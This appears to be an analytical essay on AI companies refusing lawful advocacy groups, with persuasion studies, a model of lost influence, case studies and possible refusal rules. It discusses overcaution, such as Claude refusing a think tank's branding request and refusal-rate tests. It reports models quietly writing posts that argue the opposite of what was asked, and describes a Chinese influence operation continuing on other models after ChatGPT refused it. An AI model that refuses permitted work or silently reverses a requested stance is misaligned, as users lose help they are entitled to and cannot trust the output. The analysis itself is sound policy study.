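An advocacy group may care more about getting its supporters to act than about changing opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The increase in signing was mainly among people who already supported the petition, although the conversations mainly changed the opinions of those who did not. A campaign chatbot might therefore be most useful for mobilising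 the people on a group's own mailing list.

All these participants were paid to have the conversation. By contrast, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 Americans a general-purpose assistant to use for their own purposes. For some, the assistant argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted into a conversation. Others used a normal assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

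Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a specific proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion shifted opinion by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

Even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about economics, 40% of the people assigned to hidden persuasion had no conversation that mentioned basic income, so they never saw the argument. This lack of exposure explains only part of the weak result. Velez and colleagues estimate that people who did see the argument shifted their views by just 0.068 standard deviations, probably because a passing mention is much weaker than a sustained debate. People with the persuasive assistant were also less willing to keep using it.

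The experiment tested a case where a company steers its own chatbot. An advocacy group would find it harder to reach people this way, because few people would use a chatbot on a think tank's website every day to plan a holiday or fix a spreadsheet.

### AI that edits a leaflet

Most ordinary AI help goes into fixed material such as newsletters, reports and web pages, where AI loses the main advantage it has in conversation. In the contest with debaters, the unrestricted AI won by producing far more factual claims in the same conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested AI that had to roughly match human message length and writing speed, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A leaflet has limited space, and its author can spend all week on it, so speed does not give AI the same advantage.

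Judging from the 2025 study's figures, reading a 200-word AI message moved opinion by about 7 points, compared with 10 or 11 for a conversation with the same model. But the 7 points compare people who read the message with people who didn't. A group that is refused help will usually write its own leaflet, so the influence AI adds depends on how much more persuasive the AI version would have been.

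More elaborate AI writing is not always more effective. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested emotional letters about climate change from an imagined future person or the reader's own future child. Neither kind of letter increased support for climate policy or charitable giving more than a plain, fact-based text did.

The best evidence on AI as an editor comes from *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). In the main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political issues. An AI model then wrote a version from each person's paragraph, notes or level of agreement, which the person could edit. Another 10,017 people rated both versions without knowing which was which.

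Most writers preferred the AI version to their own. On 100-point scales, readers rated the AI versions 23 points more informative, 10 points clearer and 8 points more confident. They also rated the writers' views 4.5 points more extreme, which could put off undecided readers. All these ratings changed less when the AI worked from a full paragraph than when it worked from notes, so asking AI to polish a finished leaflet probably adds less than asking it to write one.

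In another experiment, readers had more trust in writers who had used AI, and AI text persuaded them more when the AI had done more to change how the writer came across. This suggests that AI editing can make writing more influential as well as more polished. But the writers were members of the public working on assigned subjects, while think tank staff write professionally about their own field.

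None of these experiments tested a request like Heartland's. More prominent branding might help visitors remember who organised the conference, but it adds no arguments to the site, and there is no direct evidence of how much remembering the organiser affects visitors' beliefs.

### Small groups and large ones

AI improves the work of less skilled people most. In Röttger and colleagues' study, writers who had sounded unconfident gained 18 points in apparent confidence, while those who had already sounded confident gained less than 3. Demirer and colleagues found larger gains among less active developers, and several studies of office work found larger gains among less skilled workers. A two-person campaign with no designer or press officer should therefore gain more from AI, relative to its size, than an institute that employs both. The campaign gains most when AI lets it do something it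 otherwise couldn't.

A large group may still gain more total influence because each improvement reaches more people. Suppose AI improves a newsletter enough to persuade one more reader in every hundred. A campaign with 2,000 subscribers would persuade 20 more people, and an institute with 200,000 would persuade 2,000 more. The campaign's improvement would have to be a hundred times as large to match that.

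Hackenburg and colleagues think persuasive AI could either help small charities compete with richer rivals or strengthen organisations that already have money and access. The outcome may depend on what each group lacks. AI can give a small group the skills of a larger one, but not the larger group's mailing list, advertising budget or friends in government.

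## Can a refused group get the same help elsewhere, and what is the net effect?

A group that one AI system refuses can usually get nearly the same help from another, so a refusal probably reduces its influence only slightly. Under the rough assumptions below, a group that can no longer use its preferred assistant for any of its work, but replaces 80% of what the assistant added, loses about 1.4% of its influence. The loss could be far larger if every good assistant refused the group, or if AI already did most of the group's work.

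### Rival commercial systems

A group that Claude refuses could switch to the nearest substitute, another company's assistant. OpenAI and Google both offer models that are nearly as capable. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led a combined test of science, coding and office work, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60, one point above Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

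Price would seldom stop a refused group from getting help elsewhere. Companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of a word. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and GPT-6.2 Astra costs the same. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored 57, costs a quarter as much. A 1,500-word newsletter is about 2,000 tokens, so the text alone would cost 8 cents on the most expensive models and 2 cents on Sol. Reasoning and redrafting might multiply that by ten or more, but the cost would still be trivial.

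Routine work may not need a leading model. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) remark in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks already don't justify the price of Fable 5.2. They say this as background to a benchmark of difficult work such as chip design, not as a finding, but it is plausible for writing a newsletter or a donation form.

### Open-weight models

A rival company might refuse the group too, or change its rules later. An open-weight model is safer in this respect, because nobody can take back a copy the group has downloaded. The strongest open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported in November that anyone could now deploy it independently.

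Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding how long ago a closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on an index designed for comparisons over time, and the closed model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. A closed model had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The longer delay would matter to a group that did not want to rely on a Chinese model.

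The gap looks wider on some other tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of four months overall in May 2026, but six to seven months in cybersecurity in October and about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the private tests may better predict how it will perform on a group's own work.

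Kimi's ranking also depends on the test. In October, Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reported that the model scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53. Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests in its index and now gives the model 46 (*Kimi*). GPT-6.2 Sol scores 57 on what appears to be the same version of the index. Kimi and Sol both cost $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, so a group that paid Moonshot for access would get a weaker model for the same price.

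The cheapest substitute is now usually a closed model. Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) identified the best model available at each of 201 budgets, from 1% to 300% of the cost of running GPT-5. An open-weight model was the best buy at 41% of those budgets in June but 3% at the end of October, after OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper models. Village, which sells data tools, used the prices of hosted services, so a group that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware might pay less.

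For work like Heartland's, quality should be a minor problem. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, debuted in first place in a contest where developers voted on website code without knowing which model had written it. It did worse on professional knowledge work, where Claude Fable 5 led it by 92 Elo points, which on the usual Elo scale means graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. Mozilla champions open-source software, and most of the results it collected came from the companies selling the models.

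Running a model is harder than using an app. Mozilla cites a survey of 1,411 developers in which 27% named infrastructure costs as a challenge with open models and 23% named difficult deployment, compared with 17% who said the models were not good enough. The best open-weight models need one or more servers. Smaller ones run on a good desktop computer, and Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models of this size match the leading closed models within a year. A group can also rent an open-weight model from a hosting company, but the company could drop the group, as web hosts have dropped other customers.

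### Paid staff

A refused group can still have people do the work. In the writing experiment that Ju and Aral cite, AI cut task time by 40%. At that rate, a job that takes three hours with AI would take five without it. At $40 an hour, the extra two hours cost $80, far more than access to another model. A group would therefore hire people mainly when no AI system would help, or when it wanted a person for another reason, such as their knowledge of its donors. A two-person campaign that could not afford to hire anyone might be unable to fix a broken website.

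### The Dean Phillips chatbot

In January 2024 OpenAI barred the developer of Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, a congressman challenging Joe Biden for the Democratic presidential nomination. The start-up Delphi had built the bot on OpenAI's technology for a super PAC, a political fund that can raise and spend unlimited money independently of a candidate. Dean.Bot talked with voters in real time and told them that it was an AI tool and not the real Phillips, according to Spectrum News (2024), which credited the Washington Post with breaking the story of the ban. Matt Krisiloff, one of the super PAC's founders, had been chief of staff to OpenAI's chief executive.

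OpenAI said the developer, Delphi, had knowingly broken its rules against political campaigning and impersonating people without consent. Delphi's co-founder said the company had "incorrectly" thought the rules allowed the bot, according to GigaLaw's *OpenAI Bans Developer Over Bot Mimicking Presidential Candidate*. GZERO Media reported that OpenAI shut the bot down on a Friday, only a few days after it launched. The New Hampshire primary was the following Tuesday.

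*OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action* reports that the super PAC planned to try again with an open-source model. No later report appears to show that it did. Phillips lost in New Hampshire and left the race in March.

If the replacement never appeared, lack of time is a more likely reason than lack of money. A substitute that takes two weeks to build is useless to a campaign with four days left. Money was probably not the obstacle, since the super PAC had received a $1 million donation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI suspends bot developer for Congressman Dean Phillips* (2024). The ban also put Dean.Bot in the national news, but nobody measured whether the coverage won Phillips any votes.

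Unlike the Heartland refusal, this ban removed a way of reaching an audience, and it rested on a rule that covered every candidate.

### The Chinese influence campaign

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a refusal that failed to stop a campaign. In mid-October 2025, ChatGPT refused to help a person linked to Chinese law enforcement plan an operation to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. The plan included negative comments, complaints to politicians from fake foreign residents, and accusations of far-right links.

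At the end of October the same person asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report covered five topics, all from the original plan. It also named a hashtag, which OpenAI's investigators found on X, the art site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot from late October. The campaign had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT within about two weeks.

What replaced ChatGPT is less clear. The person's reports described wider use of models running on local computers, including the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) describes these models as the likely replacement. But the reports also mentioned 300 operators in one province, who could have planned the campaign themselves.

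The campaign reached almost nobody. The YouTube videos OpenAI checked each had four views or fewer, and the campaign's most popular image on Pixiv had 108. The operators reported that platforms removed almost 200 of its accounts in the first few days. The refusal probably had little to do with the campaign's low reach, because the same organisation's other work did poorly too. In one report, the organisation counted more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (0.3%) drew over 300 shares or comments.

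Some of the evidence comes from the operators' claims about their own work, which OpenAI could only partly check. A police force with hundreds of staff can also replace a refused service more easily than a small charity can. Still, a lawful group that wants routine help several companies openly sell should find a substitute more easily than a covert campaign did.

### An illustrative estimate

The net effect of refusal depends on how much AI adds to a group's output, how much of that addition the group can replace, and how much its influence depends on its output. No study has measured all three for an advocacy group, so the values here are illustrative assumptions.

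Suppose AI raises the group's output by 30%, from 1.00 to 1.30, about the same as the gain in finished software releases described earlier. Suppose also that influence is proportional to output raised to the power 0.3. The exponent is below 1 to reflect the evidence that audiences grow more slowly than output. Doubling output would then raise influence by 23% (2^0.3 = 1.23).

OpenAI's report contains an example of why producing content achieves so little by itself. A Russian-linked operation had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and investigators found six of them on different accounts. The most successful got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least successful got 57 views on an account with 827 followers. The gap in followers probably explains most of the gap in views.

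If the group loses its assistant but replaces 80% of the gain elsewhere, it keeps 0.24 of the extra 0.30, so its output falls from 1.30 to 1.24. Its influence falls by about 1.4%, to (1.24 ÷ 1.30)^0.3 = 0.986 of its previous level. If it replaces none of the gain, its output falls to 1.00 and its influence falls by about 7.6%.

Publicity from the refusal would cancel these losses if it raised influence by 1.4% or 8.2%, respectively. The 8.2% is slightly larger than the corresponding loss because it is a percentage of the group's reduced influence.

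Those gains would have to last as long as the loss to offset it. If the group goes without its assistant for a year but the publicity lasts only a month, its influence that month would have to be about 17% higher to make up for a 1.4% loss, and almost double for a 7.6% loss.

The estimate assumes that the group can't use the assistant for any of its work. If the assistant refuses a twentieth of the work and the group replaces 80% of that help, the group's influence falls by about 0.07%. The Heartland refusal concerned one part of one website, so its direct effect was probably even smaller. A little useful publicity could outweigh such a small loss, though most refusals get no publicity.

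### Which assumption matters most

The general formula for the loss, where *g* is the output gain from AI, *r* is the share of it that the group replaces and *a* is the exponent, is:

loss = 1 − ((1 + *rg*) ÷ (1 + *g*))^*a*

Changing one input at a time, and leaving the others at 30%, 80% and 0.3, gives:

| Input | Value | Loss of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the gain replaced | 95% | 0.3% |
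| | 50% | 3.6% |
| | 0% | 7.6% |
| Output gain from AI | 10% | 0.5% |
| | 100% | 3.1% |
| | 900% (ten times the output) | 5.8% |
| Exponent | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| | 0.5 | 2.3% |
| | 1 | 4.6% |

The share of the output gain that a refused group can replace matters most. The loss of influence is zero if the group replaces the whole gain and 7.6% if it replaces none. The share also limits how much the size of the gain can matter. If the exponent is 0.3, a group that replaces 80% of the gain can't lose more than 6.5% of its influence, however large that gain is. The exponent matters almost as much, since halving it roughly halves the loss, and researchers know even less about its value.

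The lag of open-weight models gives a rough estimate of how much of the gain from AI a refused group could keep. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, about 48 months ago. If the gain has grown steadily since then, a group using a model three months behind would lose about a sixteenth of it, and a group using one ten months behind would lose about a fifth. Keeping 80% of the gain therefore corresponds to the longest lag in the benchmark comparisons, and a group that switched to a leading closed model should do better.

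The gain may not have grown steadily. If half of it came in the past year, as better agents were released, a model ten months behind would replace only about 58% of the gain. The loss of influence would then be 3.0%.

### When the estimate fails

The estimate is too low if all the providers refuse together. Suppose each of five assistants has a 10% chance of refusing a task. If their decisions were independent, all five would refuse once in 100,000 times. If they refused for the same reason, all five could refuse one time in ten. Models currently differ widely in what they refuse, so the true rate is probably much closer to the lower figure. A group refused by all five could still turn to open-weight models, but some of those refuse political work too.

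The loss also becomes much larger when agents do most of a group's work. If AI multiplied output by ten and the group could replace none of that gain, its influence would fall by half. Even with good substitutes, moving a set of agents to another model takes longer than opening another app, and price would also matter. Generating 100 million tokens a month costs $4,000 at Fable 5.2's output price, but $1,000 at Kimi's.

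Open-weight substitutes could also fall further behind closed models. Epoch AI estimated their average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The change is small, and Raschka's figure for December is also about three months. But if closed models improved faster than open ones and their makers shared the same restrictions, a refused group would have to rely on increasingly outdated tools.

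Finally, influence does not always vary smoothly with output, because a delay of a few days can make some work worthless. A submission to a public consultation is worth nothing a day after the deadline, and Dean.Bot was worth little after the primary. The formula spreads losses evenly over a year, so it does not account for such cases.

### A field experiment

A university could measure the effect with volunteers. It would recruit lawful advocacy groups from opposing sides of several issues, record their output for three months, and randomly assign each group to one of three conditions for the next six:

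- The group has a leading assistant that helps with all its lawful work.
- The same assistant declines its web design, newsletters and reports, but the group may use any substitute.
- The group agrees to do those tasks without any AI.

Researchers could compare the three averages to estimate how much of the gain from AI help groups replace with substitutes. If output averaged 130 with full help, 124 with substitutes and 100 without AI, the groups would have replaced 24 of the 30 extra units, or 80%. They should count finished work rather than drafts, have people grade its quality without knowing which condition it came from, and record the extra time and money that groups spent.

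Measuring influence directly would take far more groups. Suppose that, after adjusting for earlier results, similar groups' outcomes typically differ by about 30%. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting each of these effects would require:

| Effect | Groups needed in each condition |
|---|---|
| Output falls from 130 to 100 | About 20 |
| Output falls from 130 to 124 | About 630 |
| Influence falls by 7.6% | About 230 |
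| Influence falls by 1.4% | About 7,000 |

A trial with 50 groups in each condition could show that AI raises output, but a finding of no change in influence would be almost no evidence against a 1.4% loss.

Researchers could estimate how output affects influence in a separate experiment, because a single group may have tens of thousands of subscribers. They would randomly assign some subscribers to get more newsletters than others, or some to get an AI-edited version and others a version written by staff alone. They would then survey everyone's beliefs and record who signed petitions or donated. Combining these results with those of the main experiment would give an estimate of the lost influence without having to recruit 7,000 groups.

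This design would measure the loss of help but not the backlash, because volunteers who have agreed to refusals are unlikely to feel wronged or complain to a newspaper. An AI company could run a more realistic test when it corrects a model that refuses too much lawful work. It would give the corrected model to a random half of its customers a few months early, let independent researchers compare what the advocacy groups in each half published, and count how many groups complained publicly. The other customers would keep the existing model in the meantime, so no group would face more refusals than before.

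## What else weighs for and against refusing?

A refusal that barely changes a group's influence can still be right or wrong for other reasons. A company may not want to help spread claims it thinks are harmful, even if the group will find another supplier. But the company may have misjudged the group, and refusing gives a private business power over lawful speech. The case against refusing seems stronger for a request like Heartland's, because making branding more prominent is very different from making a false statement.

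### Taking part in harm

Claude defended its refusal by predicting the "downstream effect" of a better website. If Heartland then got the same design ideas from ChatGPT, the refusal did not prevent that effect. A better argument for refusing is that people should not take part in harm, whether or not their refusal prevents it. For example, a printer can refuse to print a leaflet that falsely tells parents a vaccine causes autism even if a rival will print it, and the rival's willingness would be a poor excuse for accepting the job.

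Campaigners have made a similar argument about Google and Heartland. In October 2024, Friends of the Earth (2024) and 11 other groups, backed by 41,185 individuals, asked Google to stop running adverts on Heartland's content and sharing the revenue with the institute. Since 2021, Google's rules had banned adverts on content that contradicts the scientific consensus on the existence and causes of climate change. Google had withdrawn adverts from some of Heartland's content earlier in 2024, but the campaigners were still finding them on Heartland videos. In its *Heartland Institute Letter*, CAAD, the coalition behind the campaign, accused Google of "abetting the fossil fuel industry" for money.

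Besides complicity, the campaigners also argued that the adverts helped disinformation spread. Their complicity argument is stronger than the one against Claude, because Google was paying publishers and earning money each time someone saw an advert beside a false claim. An AI company pays the group nothing and collects the same subscription fee whatever the group writes.

Responsibility also depends on how directly the help contributes to the harm. An assistant that writes a false claim about climate data is the claim's author, while one that suggests a better place for a logo is providing something closer to routine office support. Someone who supports the refusal could reply that a website is a single product, so a designer who knows its purpose is partly responsible for the text even if they work only on the layout. That argument is reasonable for a freelance designer, who has a personal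 conscience and a few clients. It is less persuasive for a company with millions of customers, because its refusals affect so many people that they work more like a public policy.

### Many small refusals

A bit like votes, refusals could also matter collectively even when each one achieves nothing by itself. If designers, printers, advertisers and AI companies all turn a group down, other people may conclude that respectable businesses do not work with it. Politicians might then avoid its conferences and journalists might stop quoting it.

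Refusals can shape norms only if people know about them. Google's advertising rule is public, and companies publicly cut ties with the National Rifle Association (NRA) after a 2018 school shooting. A chatbot's refusal is normally private, so a company that wanted to shape norms would do better to publish its position. However, public refusals can also win a group sympathy, and nobody appears to have measured whether AI refusals change a group's standing.

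Norms can also spread further than their first supporters intended. Google's 2021 rule covered claims about the existence and causes of climate change. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) later asked Google to extend it to claims that global warming is "beneficial or harmless" and that "climate solutions won't work". Some versions of these claims contradict good evidence, but whether a particular solution will work often depends on costs and politics, on which informed people disagree. A norm against helping people who deny warming could gradually extend to people who oppose a carbon tax.

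If suppliers may refuse lawful groups whose message they consider harmful, suppliers on either side of a dispute could do so. For example, a conservative owner of an AI company could refuse to help environmental campaigners.

### Mistakes and private power

A fairly accurate model that refuses groups based on their reputation will still often refuse the wrong ones. Suppose 1,000 lawful groups ask for help, and 50 of them mainly spread false claims. A model that correctly flags 90% of those 50 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would refuse 45 misleading groups and about 48 others. Just over half of the refusals would be mistakes, because misleading groups are a small minority of those asking.

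The refused group also has little chance to get the mistake corrected. Some providers let customers appeal account suspensions, according to Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) in a report for the Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University. But when a model refuses a request in the middle of a chat, the user can normally only argue with the model.

The report calls safeguards "both natural and necessary" and asks whether companies define them clearly and keep them proportionate. Most do badly on that test. None of the seven companies that banned disinformation both defined it clearly and explained what harm the ban was meant to prevent. The eighth company, xAI, had no such ban. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues warn that without clearer rules, AI systems could become "algorithmic gatekeepers" of public debate.

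They also gave eight models 64 lawful but controversial prompts each, on subjects such as transgender athletes and the origin of Covid-19. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 both supplied arguments for all 24 positions when asked what people who held them would say, but Claude wrote only 58% of the 40 Facebook posts requested and GPT-5 wrote 68%. Grok 4 completed all 64 requests. This matters for advocacy groups because they need finished posts more than summaries of their own arguments.

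Each model received each prompt only once, so the percentages are rough, but the change over time is clearer. In a smaller test in February 2024, Anthropic's model had written none of the Facebook posts. If refusals keep becoming rarer, the danger of private gatekeeping will shrink without any new law.

A group that is refused outright at least knows to look elsewhere. In a chapter for Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University tested models from OpenAI and DeepSeek with opinion questions drawn from news headlines. Neither model refused anything, but when asked for a social media post answering "no", each wrote one answering "yes" 22% of the time. When asked for a "yes" post, OpenAI's model wrote a "no" post 11% of the time and DeepSeek's did so 13% of the time. Greene and Shapiro used another AI model to classify the posts, so some apparent switches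 may be classification errors. An employee would probably spot a reversed post but might miss an argument the model had weakened.

Kendal complains in Blaze Media that AI companies apply values "most Americans never voted for", but the public may be less hostile to refusals than that suggests. An article published by FIRE, an American free speech group, describes a survey in which people were comfortable with strict limits on what chatbots can produce. The article presents this as a concern, because a majority may be happy for companies to restrict views it dislikes.

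Another objection to refusing is that it gives groups unequal access, which can be unfair however little influence the refused group loses. A shop that turns away a customer over their politics treats that customer unfairly even if the shop next door sells the same goods. Similarly, Heartland could fairly object if Claude designed websites for its opponents but not for Heartland, even if Heartland quickly found another assistant.

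### Is AI like electricity?

Kendal compares AI companies to a power company that refuses to supply a newspaper because of its editorials. Like electricity, AI is a general tool. An organisation can use it for accounts, translations and its website, so losing access could affect nearly everything the organisation does.

But a group that Claude refuses can usually switch to another assistant, while a newspaper that loses its electricity can't easily switch networks, because most buildings have only one connection. The comparison would fit much better if every good model refused the same groups.

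An AI model that writes for an advocacy group determines the wording, whereas electricity has no effect on the content of the newspaper it helps print. An assistant doing this work is more like a ghostwriter, and few people think a ghostwriter must accept every client. It is closer to a utility when it repairs a donation form.

Kendal accepts this difference in part. He thinks AI should refuse to help with fraud, violence or child exploitation, so he already expects an AI company to judge some requests, whereas a power company does not check its customers' documents for fraud before supplying them. He disagrees with Anthropic about which requests it should refuse.

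The electricity comparison is therefore a better argument against closing a lawful group's whole account than against declining to write a particular piece. A group that is refused one false paragraph can still use the AI for everything else.

### Political pressure on AI companies

Companies that refuse political work, or appear biased, can draw officials' attention. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. According to Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, he alleged that their chatbots had put Donald Trump last when asked to rank the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey threatened the companies with a claim of deceptive business practices and demanded internal documents about how they suppress or select content.

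No lawsuit or settlement from the inquiry appears to have become public. But an inquiry can harm a company without reaching court. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told Platformer that winning is often not the main aim of such letters, because the documents may contain messages that embarrass the company. She also said that a company's legal rights matter little if it has political reasons to appease the official.

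*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an order Trump signed on 23 July 2025, allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". One of its examples of bias is a model that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races.

The order applies to models the government buys and does not require an AI company to help Heartland. Its Federal Register text says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models sold privately. But a company may not want to maintain different political behaviour for agencies and for everyone else, so the order could also affect the models private customers use.

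Agencies have since put it into practice:

- On 11 December 2025 the White House budget office issued OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to add the principles to their contract rules and let staff report outputs that violate them.
- In May 2026 the energy department issued its own instructions, the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026).

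A supplier that refuses to correct a violation could lose its contract, according to *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The budget office's guidance expires in December 2027 unless the government extends it. No company is yet known to have lost a contract because its model refused to help an advocacy group.

Anthropic had also faced criticism in the conservative press before Kendal's column appeared. On 5 May, *AI Claims Political Neutrality* (Lucas, 2026) reported in the Daily Signal that left-leaning donors had funded groups advising Anthropic on its election safeguards. Anthropic replied that it works with experts from across the political spectrum and tests for bias before every launch. One of the advisers was the Future of Free Speech, a think tank whose 2024 tests found that chatbots refused right-of-centre requests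 more often than left-of-centre ones. Its advisory role is also relevant to its assessments of Anthropic.

Being more welcoming to conservatives also brings criticism. A week after Kendal's column, Santarsiero reported in *Anthropic Crowdsourced Ethics Feedback at a Far-Right London Confab* (DeSmog, 2026) that an Anthropic employee had sought "moral voices" for future models at a conference of the Alliance for Responsible Citizenship. A company can't escape political criticism whether it refuses or helps, but it is easier to defend if it applies the same rule to both sides.

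### What *NRA v. Vullo* forbids

American officials may criticise a company for serving certain customers, but they may not threaten it into dropping them. The Supreme Court applied this principle unanimously in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* in May 2024. Maria Vullo, then New York's regulator of banks and insurers, had publicly urged them to reconsider their links with the NRA after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida.

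The NRA alleged that Vullo went further in private, telling executives at the insurer Lloyd's that her department would be less interested in their unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups (opinion reproduced by FindLaw, 2024). The Court held that, if this was true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment by using her power over insurers to punish the NRA's speech. That would be so even though insurance is an ordinary business service and some of the NRA's insurance programmes broke the law.

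According to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024), courts separating persuasion from coercion often consider the official's tone, whether the official has power over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences. The Supreme Court called these factors helpful but did not make them a fixed test.

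Under *Vullo*, a regulator could say that AI companies should be ashamed to design websites for Heartland, but could not offer to drop an investigation into a company if it cut Heartland off. Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, applied the same reasoning to Bailey's letters. She told Platformer that he could not threaten a consumer protection case to change how chatbots rank presidents.

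The ruling does not require any company to serve anyone, because the First Amendment restricts the government, not a private company that turns down a client on its own initiative. The insurer MetLife ended a discount scheme for NRA members after the shooting, and the decision did not require it to bring the scheme back. *Vullo* therefore gives Heartland no right to Claude's help, though other laws, such as those against religious discrimination, may limit some refusals.

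The protection is also weaker in practice, because an official who pressures an AI company may lose the constitutional argument without personally paying damages. A lower court later decided that Vullo was immune from paying damages herself, and the Supreme Court declined to review that decision in February 2026 (Foretek, 2026, *Supreme Court Won't Review NRA's Qualified Immunity Case*).

### Three rules for the same website

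A company could decide which work to refuse by looking at who is asking, what they are doing, or what the text claims. For example, a think tank that disputes mainstream climate science might ask an assistant to redesign its website. It wants a clearer menu, a working donation form, a page arguing against a carbon tax, and a headline making the false claim that the world has not warmed since 1998.

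| Rule | What the think tank gets | Who is wrongly refused | What harm gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse by speaker | Nothing | Disputed groups that want harmless work, and groups the model has misjudged | False claims from groups the model does not recognise |
| Refuse by conduct | Everything, including the headline | Some satirists and groups with legitimate bulk mailings | False claims that a group makes openly under its own name |
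| Decline specific falsehoods | Everything except the headline | People whose unpopular claim turns out to be right | A polished site to which staff add the headline themselves |

Of these rules, only refusing by speaker lets a company avoid all involvement with a group it thinks harmful. It is also the crudest, because the think tank would lose help with its donation form over a headline that someone else could have written. The think tank could get around the rule by leaving out its name, so the rule would mostly apply to groups that are honest about who they are.

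The rule would be easy to explain if the company published a list of banned groups and its reasons for including them. Without a list, a group can't know whether it is banned until a model refuses to help it. Outsiders could check for unequal treatment by changing only the group's name in a request, but they couldn't tell whether the company intended the difference.

A conduct rule forbids things such as fraud, impersonation and mass automation, whoever does them. OpenAI's limits on mass campaign messaging follow this approach. The rule is fairly easy to explain because users can see what they did wrong and change it. Compliance is harder to check when the conduct happens outside the conversation. If a user requests 500 versions of a letter, it's hard to tell from the conversation whether 500 real supporters will sign them or one person will invent the names. The rule's main weakness is that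 it would let the model write the false headline.

If the assistant instead declines only specific falsehoods, it can build the website without the false headline and explain that the headline contradicts the temperature record. The think tank can dispute that explanation, and an outsider can check it against the evidence. The assistant would keep the carbon tax page, because opposing a tax is a political position, but it should decline to include any invented figures.

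This rule still depends on the model being right. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues include the theory that Covid-19 leaked from a laboratory among the topics people should be able to argue about. A model that treated the theory as a settled falsehood would wrongly refuse to help someone argue for it. They also point out that international human rights law does not let governments restrict information simply because it is false. That law does not bind companies in the same way, and declining to write a sentence is much milder than banning it, but the principle is a good reason to refuse only clear factual errors.

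Some falsehoods would get through anyway. A group can mislead people with carefully selected facts, and a user may get the model to produce false claims by pressing it repeatedly. Thornhill Verma (2026), in *AI chatbots drop climate facts under pressure*, reported in November that chatbots stop giving accurate climate information when users press them. A company would need to test its model in long conversations as well as on single requests.

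The conduct and content rules work well together. The conduct rule would stop the think tank from using fake supporters, and the content rule would stop the assistant from writing the false headline. Together they would block far fewer harmless requests than a ban on the group would. The think tank could still add the headline itself, so the rules would not satisfy someone who thinks any help is complicity. Neither rule would have blocked the branding request that Kendal's colleague made.
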